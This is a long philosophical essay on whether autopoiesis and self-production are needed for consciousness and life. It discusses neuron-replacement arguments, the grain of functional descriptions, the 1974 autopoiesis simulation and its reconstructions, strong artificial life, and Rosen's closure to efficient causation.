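Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice*, answer the replacement argument by appealing directly to autopoiesis. In their view, a chip copies a neuron's role but not its part in a living boundary, so as chips replace more neurons, the patient's thoughts feel increasingly mechanical or foreign, until experience stops and only "a speaking automaton" is left. Bekkers and Ciaunica are idealists. They think that consciousness is fundamental and that a self-producing body is how an individual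 conscious subject appears from outside, but other enactivists need not share this metaphysics.

This is close to Searle's story, and Chalmers' reply also applies to it. If the patient notices that her thoughts feel foreign, something in her should be able to register the change, but her functional organization is the same as before. Bekkers and Ciaunica could say that the feeling changes without her noticing, but then she is in Joe's position.

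They also cite experience with artificial limbs, which they call only a partial analogue. One user described a prosthesis as "fitting a dead thing to your live body", and between 90 and 98 per cent of amputees have a vivid phantom limb. This is weak evidence about Chalmers' case because ordinary prostheses don't send the nervous system the same signals as the original limb, so a functionalist would expect them to feel different. The evidence suggests that prostheses feel more natural when surgeons connect them to living nerves, but this restores some of the missing signals as well as involving living tissue.

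Bekkers and Ciaunica say it would be evidence against their view if someone with a fully silicon brain behaved as before and reported no change. But they predict that behaviour, which includes reports, will stay the same, so the patient would report no change whether or not their view was correct. Chalmers similarly said there was no point in performing his own switch experiment, because we already know that the patient would report a constant red. He thought her report would still be hard to dispute, but someone who doubts that such a patient's reports match her experience has no reason to trust it.

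Functionalists can also answer that self-maintenance is an accident of evolution. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) uses the name "organismic functionalism" for the view that consciousness requires a self-maintaining organism, and notes that a computational functionalist would say the conscious beings we know of just happen to be organisms that keep themselves alive. The replacement arguments give this answer some support, but only for someone who already trusts the patient's judgments.

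*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) is more accommodating. It argues that if some physical structure matters to consciousness, we should include it in what we try to duplicate, and that critics have to say what the structure is. Enactivists have a fairly precise answer, which is closure of constraints. But a functionalist who then includes self-production in what must be duplicated concedes that a chip that copies only signals is not a complete duplicate.

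### Replacement parts that maintain themselves

Suppose the surgeons use artificial cells instead of chips. Each cell sends the same signals as the neuron it replaces. It also takes up material from the blood and rebuilds its own membrane and channels. The body depends on these cells to control breathing and digestion, and the cells depend on the body for supplies. This replacement preserves both Chalmers' organization and the autopoietic one. If the surgeons replaced the rest of the body in the same way, the result would be a living organism with an unfamiliar chemistry.

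An enactivist who accepts Thompson's definition has no reason to say that such a patient has stopped making sense of the world. Nor can she argue that the patient's experience will fade because the parts no longer produce themselves. If she still denies that the patient is conscious, she must think that something about the original material matters for its own sake, and she is no longer arguing from autopoiesis. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) discusses an objection of this kind, that even a perfect silicon duplicate of a human being would lack consciousness because consciousness depends on the intrinsic nature of carbon. It also gives a practical reason to doubt that such a duplicate could exist, since a silicon being in air like ours would breathe out silicon dioxide, which is sand.

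An enactivist needs the parts of the whole organism, including the replacements, to produce one another. It isn't enough for each replacement part to maintain itself. Chips with their own power supplies and repair kits, for example, would keep working if the patient died. Each chip might be autonomous, but the chips and the body would not sustain one another, so the patient would be more like a host carrying a colony of helpful machines.

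Some enactivists might also require the right history. Bekkers and Ciaunica say that a subject must have built itself up from simpler beginnings, while constantly at risk of breaking down. The patient grew from a single cell, but a factory made her new neurons, and it is unclear whether her history or the neurons' history should count. Chalmers admits that his dancing qualia argument cannot exclude a dependence on history, because flipping a switch does not change anyone's past. He finds this dependence implausible, since the past would have to affect present experience without leaving any present physical trace. Maturana and Varela's definition does not support a history requirement either, because it describes only how a system's processes are related.

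Bekkers and Ciaunica say at one point that a subject must be autopoietic but need not be made of carbon, and at another that a genuinely autopoietic system made of a different material would count against their view. The first statement fits their argument better. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms, but that artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things.

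General anaesthesia reverses the original case by changing the signals while the metabolism continues. The patient's neurons keep rebuilding themselves, but she no longer has experiences like those she had when awake. Bekkers and Ciaunica accept this, and say that she remains conscious only in their broader sense of being a living subject. So even if autopoiesis is necessary for consciousness, it does not determine what someone experiences, or whether she experiences anything in Chalmers' sense. An enactivist theory of consciousness would also need an account of neural activity, which could include much of what Chalmers calls functional organization.

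## How finely the organization must be specified, and which materials could have it

The artificial cells in the last thought experiment sent a neuron's signals and also rebuilt themselves. Whether anything but a living neuron could do both depends on how closely the replacement must match the original, a question philosophers call the problem of grain. A coarse description of an organization fits many materials but may leave out what matters for having a mind, while a very fine one may fit only the chemistry it came from.

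In *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, Pober and Schwitzgebel call a property "substrate flexible" to the extent that different materials can realize it. They point out that a property usually becomes less flexible as its description gets more detailed. Many materials will do for a corkscrew, but few will do for a moulded plastic corkscrew of one exact shape. So we can't say how many materials could support life or mind until we specify how much detail those words cover.

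### Schwitzgebel's dilemma

Eric Schwitzgebel put the problem as a dilemma in the comments on his blog post *Minimal Autopoiesis in an AI System* (2025). Defenders of multiple realizability say that consciousness could exist in another material because that material could perform the same functions. Their opponents answer that it could not perform exactly the same ones. The defenders must then either describe the functions more coarsely, which weakens their claim that those functions are enough for consciousness, or find an argument that doesn't rely on sameness of function.

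He was replying to a reader who had described a version of the opponents' answer that applies to autopoiesis. Suppose one function of a yeast cell is to build and maintain yeast. A silicon organism would build and maintain silicon organisms, so it would not have that function. No autopoietic function could then be multiply realizable, because each new realizer would make a different product.

This follows only if the description names the product. Compare two conditions on a system x:

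- x builds and maintains yeast.
- There is a type T such that x is of type T, and x builds and maintains things of type T.

Yeast meets both conditions, and the silicon organism meets the second. Maturana and Varela's definition has the second form, since it requires a network to regenerate itself but does not specify what the network is made of. The reader gave much the same reply, adding that the two organisms might have radically different kinds of consciousness, which most functionalists would readily accept.

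However, a fire also maintains a thing of its own type, so the second condition is too coarse. Enactivists can exclude fires by also requiring adaptivity or closure of constraints, but each added requirement makes the description finer. They need a reason to stop before the description fits only the cells we already know.

### Why an exact silicon duplicate may be impossible

Chalmers' replacement argument assumes that a chip could do a neuron's job. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Are Weird Aliens Conscious?*, credits Rosa Cao, Ned Block and Peter Godfrey-Smith with showing why this is probably false. For example, neurons release nitric oxide, a gas that passes through cell membranes and acts on structures inside other cells. A chip wired only to its neighbours' signals would miss it. Pober and Schwitzgebel add that a neuron's membrane has tens of thousands of ion channels, which respond to different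 chemicals, and that many changes build up inside the cell without making it fire immediately. They conclude that probably only another biological neuron could match all this.

Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, argues more generally that a function limits what can perform it. The brain's greyish-pink colour has no function, yet she doubts that any set of green materials could duplicate everything the brain does. Familiar examples like corkscrews mislead us because they have one simple job. Evolution has intertwined the brain's metabolism with its information processing. ATP supplies energy and also carries signals between neurons, so an engineer who replaced it with another fuel would change the signalling too.

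Cao points out that her argument is compatible with Chalmers' principle, which leaves open what could share a brain's organization. Her doubt concerns the whole range of a brain's functions. She is more optimistic about narrow abilities tested under restricted conditions, because far fewer of the brain's properties matter to them.

Cao still considers herself a functionalist. She says a functionalist and an identity theorist could agree about which creatures have minds, but for different reasons. She quotes Lycan's remark that "neuron" can be as much a functional description as "pain", and concludes that a very fine-grained functionalism leads towards biological chauvinism. A functionalist who accepts such a fine grain can no longer use functionalism to show that computers could have minds, since no computer would have the required functions.

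Godfrey-Smith also favours a fine-grained functionalism, which *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* compares to Thompson's enactivism. He suggests that large-scale rhythms, which depend on ions moving in the fluid around neurons, may help unify consciousness. Block goes further with what he calls the "meat hypothesis", that consciousness may depend on the mechanisms that fill the functional roles as well as on the roles themselves.

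*From cacophony to hierarchy* reports that Block's evidence includes the comb jellies, which may have been the first animals. At one stage of their lives, their nervous system is entirely electrical except where it meets the environment. Their lineage has produced no strong candidates for consciousness, whereas animals whose neurons communicate by chemical transmitters have. This evidence is only suggestive, because comb jellies differ from us in many other ways. Block also doesn't require the particular ions that our neurons use, so even his hypothesis allows some variation in material.

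*From cacophony to hierarchy* distinguishes two reasons for restricting materials. A constraint is indirect when the job is what matters, but only one kind of mechanism can in fact do it. A constraint is direct when the mechanism matters in itself, so a different mechanism would not be enough even if it did the job. Cao's constraint is indirect, while Block's hypothesis suggests a direct one. Thompson's doubts about robots without anything like a metabolism also express an indirect constraint, since they concern whether such robots could do the job.

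Both sorts of constraint narrow the range of possible realizers, but not to one. If consciousness required electrochemical signalling, many different electrochemical systems might still be conscious. The distinction between them may also be less sharp than it looks. Some philosophers think that physics describes only structure and dynamics, so that an electron's charge is just what it makes the electron do. If they are right, a claim about materials is a very fine-grained functional claim, and Block would differ from Cao only in how much detail he thinks matters.

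A description of an organization can also be too detailed. Cao quotes the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta, who argues that living cells may be crucial to the brain's functions even though those functions are multiply realized. Organisms keep their functions stable while their molecules constantly change, so the important patterns may show up only at an intermediate level. Enactivists have a special reason to agree, because they define an organization as what stays the same while the structure changes. If a description stopped fitting a cell after a minute of normal molecular change, it could not be a description of the cell's organization. But this rules out only the most detailed descriptions. A description could still allow for ordinary turnover while excluding every unfamiliar chemistry.

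### Consciousness without duplication

Pober and Schwitzgebel accept the case against silicon duplicates but think it proves little about other minds. It may show that humanlike consciousness needs a humanlike brain. It does not show that every kind of consciousness does. They therefore take the second way out of the dilemma, with an argument that does not rely on sameness of function:

1. At least a thousand species in the observable universe have, at some time, plans, language and cooperation about as complex as ours.
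2. These species are not all built from the same kinds of molecule.
3. Without evidence to the contrary, we should not assume that we are specially lucky among such species in being conscious.
4. Some species built from different molecules are therefore probably conscious.

They call this a Copernican argument, after the principle that the Earth has no privileged place in the universe. Its first premise is cautious by the standards of the field, since it requires only one such species per billion galaxies. An enactivist could accept the whole argument, because any species that evolved would presumably have to maintain itself. The argument supports the possibility of consciousness in unfamiliar chemistries, but it doesn't settle whether those aliens are conscious because they are alive or because their behaviour is complex.

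That difference matters when the argument is extended to machines, and Pober and Schwitzgebel themselves disagree about it. Pober would assume that present-day computer chips cannot support consciousness until someone gives a reason to think they can. Schwitzgebel sees no good reason to exclude chips because of their material if they can support sufficiently sophisticated behaviour.

### How much of the body matters

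The problem of grain also arises for the body outside the brain. In 2004 Lawrence Shapiro criticized "body neutrality", the idea that a mind's character does not depend on the kind of body it has. Cao describes Shapiro's argument as a counterpart of her own, in which mental functions limit what the whole body can be like.

Hearing provides a simple example. We locate sounds partly by comparing when they reach each ear. If the ears are a distance d apart, a sound from an angle θ to one side reaches the farther ear later by roughly

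t = (d sin θ)/c

where c is the speed of sound, about 343 metres per second. With ears 20 centimetres apart, a delay of 0.3 milliseconds means that the sound is about 31 degrees to one side. With ears 40 centimetres apart, the same delay means about 15 degrees. A brain moved into a wider head would therefore misjudge where sounds came from until it adjusted.

A functionalist can say that the role is to work out a sound's direction correctly for one's own head, whatever its width. This makes the role coarser, as did describing an organism as building things of its own type. Andy Clark, who defends both functionalism and the extended mind, conceded in 2008 that functionalism cannot be stably reconciled with full sensitivity to bodily detail. But if every detail counted, two people with different heads could not share the ability to locate a sound. Functionalists have to ignore some details,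 and so does anyone who thinks different bodies can have the same ability.

Villalobos and Razeto-Barry's definition requires the parts of an autopoietic body to stay close together. Peeters's counterexample is a brain with a wireless link to a distant body. He adapted it from Thompson and Diego Cosmelli, who had argued that any vat able to keep a brain working normally would have to be a substitute body that regulated the brain and was regulated by it. Peeters reasoned that two parts could regulate each other at a distance. He argued that enactivists should not give up multiple realizability with respect to location until the definition had more support, but he did not claim to have refuted the definition.

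Chemistry gives some support for requiring the parts of a living system to be close together. Molecules must meet to react, so the parts of a metabolism have to be near one another or exchange material through something like a bloodstream. In a cell, closeness matters indirectly, because it lets molecules meet. Radio signals work at a distance, so the same reasoning doesn't require a brain to be close to the limbs it controls.

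### Rejecting substrate independence while allowing other substrates

Bekkers and Ciaunica reject substrate independence, by which they mean the claim that a mind is a pattern that could be taken from one material and run on another. But they do not require carbon, and they call their own criterion "substrate-neutral in principle". They accept substrate independence if it means only that any material able to support the right organization will do.

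Bekkers and Ciaunica reach this position from an argument by the philosopher Jaegwon Kim. He argued that if every physical event already has a sufficient physical cause, a mental event can make a difference only by being identical to a physical one. Functionalists take this to mean that pain is whatever state plays the pain role, so they expect a silicon state that plays the same role to be pain too. Bekkers and Ciaunica instead think the physical state is how the mind appears from outside, so a system that copies the role might not have the mind.

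Even if that reading is correct, it ties each mind to its own body without settling how similar two bodies must be for both to have minds. Bekkers and Ciaunica's test is autopoiesis, which they define by what a network of processes produces. Their metaphysics is opposed to functionalism, but a functionalist about whole organisms could use the same test.

*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* identifies several different objections to digital consciousness under the name of enactivism, which helps to explain why people disagree about where enactivism stands. One is that consciousness requires a coupling with the environment that no computer could calculate. Another is that it requires analogue processing, which a digital machine could only imitate. Others appeal to the complexity of living matter, or simply to being part of a living system. In the last version, life would matter regardless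 of how it is organized, which Maturana and Varela's theory does not support.

### What chemists have found

Silicon-based organisms, philosophers' usual example of alternative life, may be physically impossible. Pober and Schwitzgebel report an analysis by Janusz Petkowski and colleagues, who concluded that silicon almost certainly cannot replace carbon as the backbone of life's large molecules. Silicon forms long chains only at very low temperatures, but attaching the other elements that would give those chains varied functions requires high temperatures.

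Less drastic changes look more feasible. Life on Earth builds its proteins mainly from twenty amino acids, but the same few elements could form about 10⁵⁴ different sets. In a search that was far from exhaustive, researchers found thousands of sets that covered a useful range of sizes and of tendencies to repel water as well as ours does. Silicon might also be attached to a carbon backbone, especially in sulphuric acid, where it can form many more kinds of stable compound than in water. Frances Arnold's laboratory has induced a bacterial protein to join silicon to carbon, which no organism is known to do naturally.

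Experiments with protocells, simple compartments that chemists make as models of early cells, bear more directly on self-production. In 2001 Pier Luigi Luisi's group described tiny hollow spheres with membranes made from a fatty acid. One reaction supplied new membrane molecules while another destroyed them, and the population of spheres could grow, hold steady or collapse, depending on how fast each reaction ran. So a boundary can be renewed without proteins or genes as it decays.

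The spheres were far from being an alternative organism. The experimenters supplied the ingredients for both reactions, and the spheres did nothing to get more or to avoid collapse. They were also carbon-based and suspended in water, and Bekkers and Ciaunica say that every autopoietic system they know of is based on carbon. The evidence makes it plausible that life does not need Earth's exact set of molecules, but it gives much less support to the idea that life could exist without carbon.

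### Four systems compared

Consider four systems. The first is a yeast cell. The second is an imagined cell that makes its membrane and catalysts from molecules unknown in life on Earth. The third is a robot that finds its own worn parts and replaces them, including those of its repair arm, with spares from a factory. The fourth is a program that models the chemistry of a cell on an ordinary computer. Which of them have the same organization depends on the grain:

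| What the description requires | Yeast cell | Cell with other chemistry | Self-repairing robot | Program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activities that depend on one another | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, among the computer's states |
| Replacement of its own worn parts | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Manufacture of its own parts | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The molecules of life on Earth | Yes | No | No | No |

A functionalist who thinks mutual dependence is enough can include all four, but she must then explain why lamps wired in a ring don't have minds. If she instead requires the molecules of life on Earth, she excludes everything but the yeast and can no longer explain why those molecules matter. The serious dispute is therefore between the two middle rows.

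Closure of constraints can settle that dispute only if we also decide how finely to describe the robot's parts. The robot's wheels carry it to the store of spares, and its arm fits new wheels. If what matters about a wheel is its position on the axle, the robot renews that itself, and the wheels and arm sustain each other. If what matters is the wheel's shape, the factory produces that, so the wheels depend on something outside the robot. Montévil and Mossio's definition covers everything a wheel needs to work, including both shape and position, so the robot probably fails their test.

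Bekkers and Ciaunica explicitly exclude such a robot. They say an autopoietic system must make its components "from raw matter", which a system maintained with prefabricated parts and an external design does not do. But animals rely on ready-made parts too. Adult humans cannot make nine of the twenty amino acids in their proteins and must get them from food. Making proteins from these amino acids meets the requirement only if proteins count as components and amino acids count as raw matter.

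That choice is reasonable, because an amino acid does nothing like the work of the enzyme it becomes part of, whereas a factory-made wheel can already do a wheel's work when the robot receives it. Still, the difference is one of degree. A robot that cast its own wheels from scrap metal but used factory-made chips would fall somewhere between the robot in the table and an animal. Enactivists who want to exclude it would have to say how much of itself a system must make, and why a mind depends on making that much.

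## Whether simulating a self-producing system produces one

A program that models a cell's chemistry makes none of its own physical parts, but its simulated parts may make one another. Enactivists have faced this puzzle from the start, because Varela, Maturana and Uribe (1974) used such a program to explain autopoiesis. In *Autopoiesis*, they presented it as a minimal case of the organization they attributed to living things.

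### The 1974 model

The program keeps track of a grid of squares. At the start, one or more squares hold a catalyst and all the others hold substrate, the raw material. A third kind of particle, the link, appears only as the program runs. Battle, in *Artificial Life as Controlled Disequilibrium*, writes the rules as chemical reactions, with K for catalyst, S for substrate and L for link:

- K + 2S → K + L: two neighbouring substrate particles beside a catalyst turn into one link.
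- Lₙ + L → Lₙ₊₁: a chain of n links gains another link.
- L → 2S: a link breaks down into substrate.

At each step the program moves particles at random, lets each catalyst make at most one link, and then destroys some links. Each link is made from two substrate particles, so making one leaves an empty square that other particles can enter. A link can bond to at most two others, so links form unbranched chains, and its two bonds cannot meet at less than a right angle. Eventually a chain may close around a catalyst.

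The closed chain acts as a membrane. Substrate can pass through it, but catalysts and free links cannot. The catalyst turns incoming substrate into links, which collect inside. When a link in the membrane breaks down, one of these free links may drift into the gap and bond with the broken ends.

Repair depends on chance, so it works only if links break down rarely. If each link breaks down with probability p at each step, a membrane of n links breaks np times per step on average. The smallest membrane with any space inside has about ten links, so with p at 0.01 it breaks about once every ten steps. Varela and colleagues found that no membrane was viable unless p was below about 0.01.

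### The missing rule

In the 1990s Barry McMullin, an engineer at Dublin City University, set out to rebuild the model. His *Computational Autopoiesis* (1997) reviewed the original algorithm, and McMullin and Varela (1997) reported the first results from a new version. They found that the published rules were not enough, because the original program had also relied on chain-based bond inhibition, a rule the 1974 paper did not mention. They rediscovered it only by reading unpublished source code for an early version.

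According to von Kamp's doctoral thesis, *Self-reproducing entities in an artificial chemistry* (2002), which McMullin supervised, the rule stops two links from bonding if either is next to a link that already has two bonds. Without the rule, the free links inside a membrane tend to bond with one another, and bonded links cannot move to make repairs.

The omission shows how much the model's self-repair depended on its programmers. Real cells also need components with suitable properties, and Varela and colleagues had said that the components of an autopoietic system cannot be simple. But a lipid has its properties whether or not they help a cell, whereas a programmer can keep adding rules until the simulated membrane survives.

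McMullin later doubted that even the rebuilt model was autopoietic. In *Some remarks on autocatalysis and autopoiesis* (2000), he roughly characterized autopoiesis as "collective autocatalysis plus spatial individuation", meaning that a set of reactions must sustain itself and also produce whatever keeps it separate from other such sets. In his summary of the paper, he concluded that none of the systems he had reviewed should count as autopoietic, though he was unsure whether this was a fault of their design or a sign that autopoiesis is harder to achieve than autocatalysis.

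One of von Kamp's two reasons for the same verdict is that a cell with a gap in its membrane is no longer autopoietic, so when the gap closes, a new cell has formed rather than the old one repairing itself. Milan Zeleny, who built a similar model in the 1970s, had described the opening and closing as the cell's natural rhythm. Von Kamp follows Maturana and Varela's requirement that autopoiesis continue without interruption, but this makes a cell's identity depend on a very brief event.

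His other, stronger reason is that nothing in the model produces the catalyst, although the catalyst carries out the only reaction that makes new components. The 1974 paper allowed for this by accepting permanent components that help to produce others, but von Kamp thinks the paper's definition of autopoiesis cannot support this exception. The model also fails Montévil and Mossio's test, because a catalyst that never wears out does not depend on any other constraint.

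These faults can be fixed. In von Kamp's extended version, catalysts make more catalysts, the membrane stays closed while its links come and go, and the cells grow and divide. He concluded that these cells are autopoietic but not alive. He argued that their particles exist only because people interpret the program's states as particles.

### Whether the authors thought it was the real thing

Varela and colleagues called their computer simulation program both a "model" and a "simple embodiment" of the autopoietic organization, and wrote that "within this universe these systems satisfy the autopoietic organization". They also thought that the phenomenon would be the same if any other space replaced physical space and any entities with the right properties replaced molecules. So they regarded the simulated cell as an instance of autopoiesis in its own space.

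Maturana and Varela required a living system to be autopoietic in physical space, and Boden confirms that neither they nor Zeleny mistook the simulation for life. As a physical example, the 1974 paper proposed a liposome (a tiny hollow sphere of lipid) whose internal reactions would produce its membrane. Luisi's group later came close to this with spheres made from a fatty acid.

Enactivists who follow Thompson in defining autopoiesis by molecular production can easily deny that the simulated cell is autopoietic. They cannot so easily deny that it is autonomous, because the definition of autonomy does not mention molecules.

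### The case for self-production on the grid

Varela's definition of autonomy applies to whatever domain a system's processes exist in. In the 1974 model, free links build up only because the membrane holds them in, and the membrane survives only because they build up. The catalyst's reaction supports this loop without depending on it. The loop itself seems closed, and the membrane makes it a unity on the grid.

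Enactivists already accept that a nervous system is a unity in the domain of behaviour and that an insect colony is a unity in a social domain. If they object that the grid is not a real domain, they need a reason for accepting those domains and rejecting this one.

Defenders of strong artificial life hold that a computer program can create something literally alive. Christopher Langton hoped for models so lifelike that they would stop being models and become examples of life. *The Ontological Basis of Strong Artificial Life* (Olson 1997) quotes his main argument, that any criteria broad enough to cover all known life will also cover certain computer processes.

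Maturana and Varela's theory provides a counterexample. Every known cell makes its own molecules and its own membrane, and no program does. Langton could reply that molecules are an accident of life on Earth. In *Artificial Life*, he pointed out that biologists have only one example of life to study, so they cannot easily tell its essential properties from its accidental ones. That is a good reason to look for other examples, but not to think that molecules are inessential, since a single example cannot show that either.

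### The hardware's share of the work

Opponents reply that the computer does all the producing. When a simulated catalyst "makes" a link, the processor reads the entries for the neighbouring squares, applies a rule and writes new entries. The catalyst's entry affects what the processor writes, but an enzyme needs no processor, because it binds to other molecules and speeds up their reaction through its own physical properties.

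The same is true of the membrane. If a program stores a grid row by row, with twenty squares in each row, two squares that touch vertically are twenty entries apart in memory. The links may form a ring on the screen, but no physical ring surrounds anything in the chip. The catalyst stays inside because the program does not let it cross a bond.

Boden's argument concerns energy. She distinguishes three things that people might mean by metabolism:

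1. depending on energy in order to exist;
2. having an individual supply of energy and using it up through behaviour;
3. using and budgeting energy to build and maintain one's own body.

Simulated creatures depend on energy. Langton and Thomas Ray, both defenders of strong artificial life, pointed out that unplugging the computer destroys them. But the creatures do not have their own supplies of energy. A program may give a simulated animal 100 units and subtract one whenever it moves, but the units are only a number stored in the program, and the electricity still comes from the wall. The "tortoises" that Grey Walter built around 1950 did have their own supplies. They were small robots that interrupted other activities to recharge their batteries.

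Neither the simulated animals nor the tortoises use energy to build and maintain their bodies, which is what biologists normally mean by metabolism. Boden thinks metabolism requires closely linked chemical reactions, because an organism has to synthesize new molecules, store energy and dispose of waste. She allows that the chemistry might be exotic, perhaps not even based on carbon.

One of Boden's examples is the computer game *Creatures*, in which players raise animals called norns. Each norn has a simulated biochemistry with 255 chemicals and a model of glucose metabolism. The game's main designer considered norns primitive forms of life, but Boden answers that there is "no actual glucose, and no actual metabolism".

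She also considers the objection that metabolism may not be essential to life, since some biologists have added evolution to the definition and perhaps others could remove metabolism. She replies that advances in biology have made metabolism look more important, not less, and that the only reason to drop it would be a functionalism about life that begs the question. Langton could make a similar complaint about her, since biologists have learned all this from life on Earth. But a norn doesn't maintain a body, whether or not we call it alive, and for enactivists who follow Jonas that is enough to conclude that nothing matters to it.

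### What simulations can realize

The theoretical biologist Howard Pattee argued in 1989 that simulation and realization are different in kind, because a simulation represents the original whereas a realization is a literal replacement for it. In a passage von Kamp quotes, Pattee wrote that a more lifelike simulation "does not at some degree of perfection become a realization of life". Simulating every molecule in a bacterium might improve a program's predictions, but the program would still only represent the molecules.

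Pattee did not think this ruled out life in a computer. In the same paper, he suggested that defenders of strong artificial life could treat the computer's symbols as an environment in its own right, and asked why life should be restricted to other environments. In 1995 he added that the answer depends on how much abstraction we accept. If we leave enough of life's material aspects out of our definition, a living computer is possible by definition.

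We therefore cannot tell from his distinction which properties a program can realize, but programs do realize some. In Ray's best-known system, Tierra, strings of code copy themselves, compete for memory and evolve. Some lose their copying instructions and become parasites that use those of other strings. When a string copies itself, the computer's memory really contains a second copy. Ray wanted evolution to take a form that suited computers, so he warned against forcing them into an "un-natural" simulation of organic life.

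This makes Tierra a better candidate for strong artificial life than any model of a cell, but it still has no metabolism. The strings do not build the memory they occupy or the processor that copies them. Boden notes that Maturana and Varela distinguished self-copying from self-reproduction and thought that only self-reproduction involves autopoiesis.

### Space, energy and levels of description

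Olson complained that defenders of strong artificial life rarely say which thing is supposed to be alive. It cannot be the abstract pattern that all copies of a program share, because that pattern never changes, and living things do. The physicist Steen Rasmussen said that the program creates another world, as real to its inhabitants as ours is to us. Olson objected that if programmers could do that, novelists could too. A program usually describes its world in more detail than a novel does, but more detail does not make a description true of anything.

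Olson thought it more defensible, though strange, to say that the organism is a physical object inside the computer. Electrical activity might unite bits of metal and silicon into a living thing, as metabolism unites atoms. An organism's atoms exist before and after it does, so the fact that the circuits exist before and after the simulated cell does not settle the matter against this view. Its defender can say that a running program arranges charges into links, just as a cell arranges atoms into molecules.

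To count those arrangements as a cell, the defender has to make three assumptions. She must assume that two entries are next to each other if the program treats them that way, however far apart they are in the machine. She must treat the electricity supply as part of the background, like sunlight, even though the simulated cell does nothing to collect, store or direct the energy. And she must assume that parts really produce other parts at the program's level of description, and that this level is not just a convenient way for people to describe the circuits.

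Her opponent also assumes more than he may realize. If a membrane must enclose something in physical space, he cannot count a nervous system as autonomous merely because its activity is closed. He also cannot dismiss the program's level just because circuits underlie it, since molecules underlie a cell. He needs the narrower claim that the parts of a self-producing system must act through their own physical properties. Lipids and enzymes do this, but the program's entries for links and catalysts do not, because what each entry does depends on how the program reads it. If a programmer swapped the codes for substrate and catalyst throughout the program and its data, the same simulated cell would appear, whereas relabelling a sugar and an enzyme would not swap their roles.

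That claim seems right for metabolism, which is a kind of physical work. It is less clear that it holds for every kind of autonomy, and an enactivist who defines autonomy only in terms of dependence has no basis for making it.

### Why functionalists need not accept simulated metabolism

Many writers assume that functionalism leads to strong artificial life. Von Kamp traces the view to strong artificial intelligence, which he equates with functionalism. Boden thinks functionalists are interested only in abstract mappings, and jokes that angels jumping on and off pinheads could satisfy Putnam's original definition.

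But a functionalist can define metabolism by a role that involves physical work, such as taking in matter and energy and using them to build and repair a body. This definition doesn't specify a particular material, but a simulated metabolism fails to meet it because it doesn't take in matter or repair a body. The functionalist can therefore agree with Boden about norns without adopting an identity theory of life.

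Chalmers thinks a simulated mind could be a mind, although he agrees that simulated digestion is not digestion. A functionalist who accepts the enactivist account of cognition would disagree with him about minds, because she would include self-production in the role a cognitive system has to play.

### Recent artificial-life models

Researchers still build autopoiesis into simulations, though many make modest claims. In *An Investigation into the Origin of Autopoiesis*, Beer uses the Game of Life glider as a toy model of how autopoietic systems might arise, and treats its relevance to the physical origin of life as a separate matter. *Biological Organisation and Viability*, a thesis by his student Gaul (2025), extends the theory from grids to automata in continuous space.

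Battle also removes the grid from the 1974 model, so particles drift and collide in continuous space, driven by random forces that represent energy from outside. With the bonding rule, the system averaged 12.46 links over half an hour. Without it, no membrane could form and the average rose to 17.56. Battle takes the difference as a sign of artificial life, because the membrane limits how much substrate reaches the catalyst.

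He then compared two simpler models that tracked only the numbers of particles. In the one without a membrane, the final number of links depended on the starting amount of substrate. In the one with a membrane, it settled at about 6.6 whatever the starting amount. Battle concludes that artificial life has the goal of surviving. However, he had put the membrane into the second model by hand and made substrate cross it more slowly as the number of links rose. The result shows that such a membrane would stabilize a cell, but not that the cell has a goal, since a thermostat also holds a quantity steady.

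*Life at the Boundary of Chemical Kinetics and Program Execution* investigates when self-replicators can emerge under real physical laws, instead of under special rules that might be hard to implement in a physical system. Models of this kind are still simulations, but they could help chemists decide what to try to build. In *Closing the Loop*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2024) propose a "computational enactivism" and a model intended to capture autopoiesis, anticipation and adaptation, though a model can capture these properties without having them.

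Rodriguez-Vergara, Rostowski and Husbands (2025), in *Strange (mental) machines*, make a related distinction using the Watt governor, a mechanical device that regulates a steam engine. A program could describe what the governor does, but that does not mean the governor runs one. They note that a program in its place would work less well.

They suggest a middle category for closed systems that behave intelligently without being alive, including some patterns in the Game of Life. They call the properties of these systems "protocognitive" and reserve "cognitive" for organisms. Thompson's theses are hard to reconcile with such a category, because they make autonomy and adaptivity sufficient for sense-making, whether or not the system is alive. The 1974 cell poses no problem for him, since it cannot detect a gap in its membrane and repairs one only when a loose link happens to drift there. But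 a programmer could add rules that detected damage and sent links towards it. Thompson would then have to deny that the simulated cell was really autonomous, or accept that it made sense of its grid.

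## Whether a self-producing organization can be computed

Everyone who rebuilt the 1974 cell assumed that a program could at least model a self-producing system, whether or not running it produced one. The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen disagreed, arguing in *Life Itself* (1991) that organisms have a kind of organization that no Turing machine can reproduce. In 2003, Juan Carlos Letelier and colleagues argued that autopoietic systems are a special case of the systems Rosen described. *A computable expression of closure to efficient causation* (Mossio, Longo and Stewart, 2009) points out that if both arguments are right, the programs of the past decades never simulated autopoiesis.

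### Rosen's three maps

Rosen borrowed two kinds of cause from Aristotle. If a function f turns a into b, we can answer "why b?" with a, the material cause, or f, the efficient cause. When a bacterium digests lactose into simpler sugars, the lactose is their material cause and the enzyme is their efficient cause. A physicist explaining a planet's motion eventually reaches a law of nature that physics can't explain further, whereas a biologist can explain the enzyme's presence by the fact that the bacterium made it.

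Rosen built this difference into his metabolism-repair systems, which have three maps:

- Metabolism, f, turns nutrients A into the cell's products B, so B = f(A).
- Repair, Φ, turns some of those products into new metabolic machinery, so f = Φ(B).
- Replication, β, uses that machinery to renew the means of repair, so Φ = β(f).

"Replication" here does not mean having offspring. Roughly, f stands for the cell's enzymes and whatever else metabolism needs, such as the membrane.

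Something must now make β, something else must make that, and so on. Rosen stopped this regress by letting the products of metabolism do β's job, which gives Φ = B(f). Metabolism then makes B, B makes Φ, and Φ renews metabolism. He called this closure to efficient causation, meaning that an organism makes everything that does the making inside it, although its raw materials come from outside. In *Closure to Efficient Causation, Computability and Artificial Life*, Cárdenas, Letelier and colleagues (2010) express this in chemical terms by saying that an organism must itself make the catalysts it needs. They consider this uncontroversial. The idea is close to closure of constraints.

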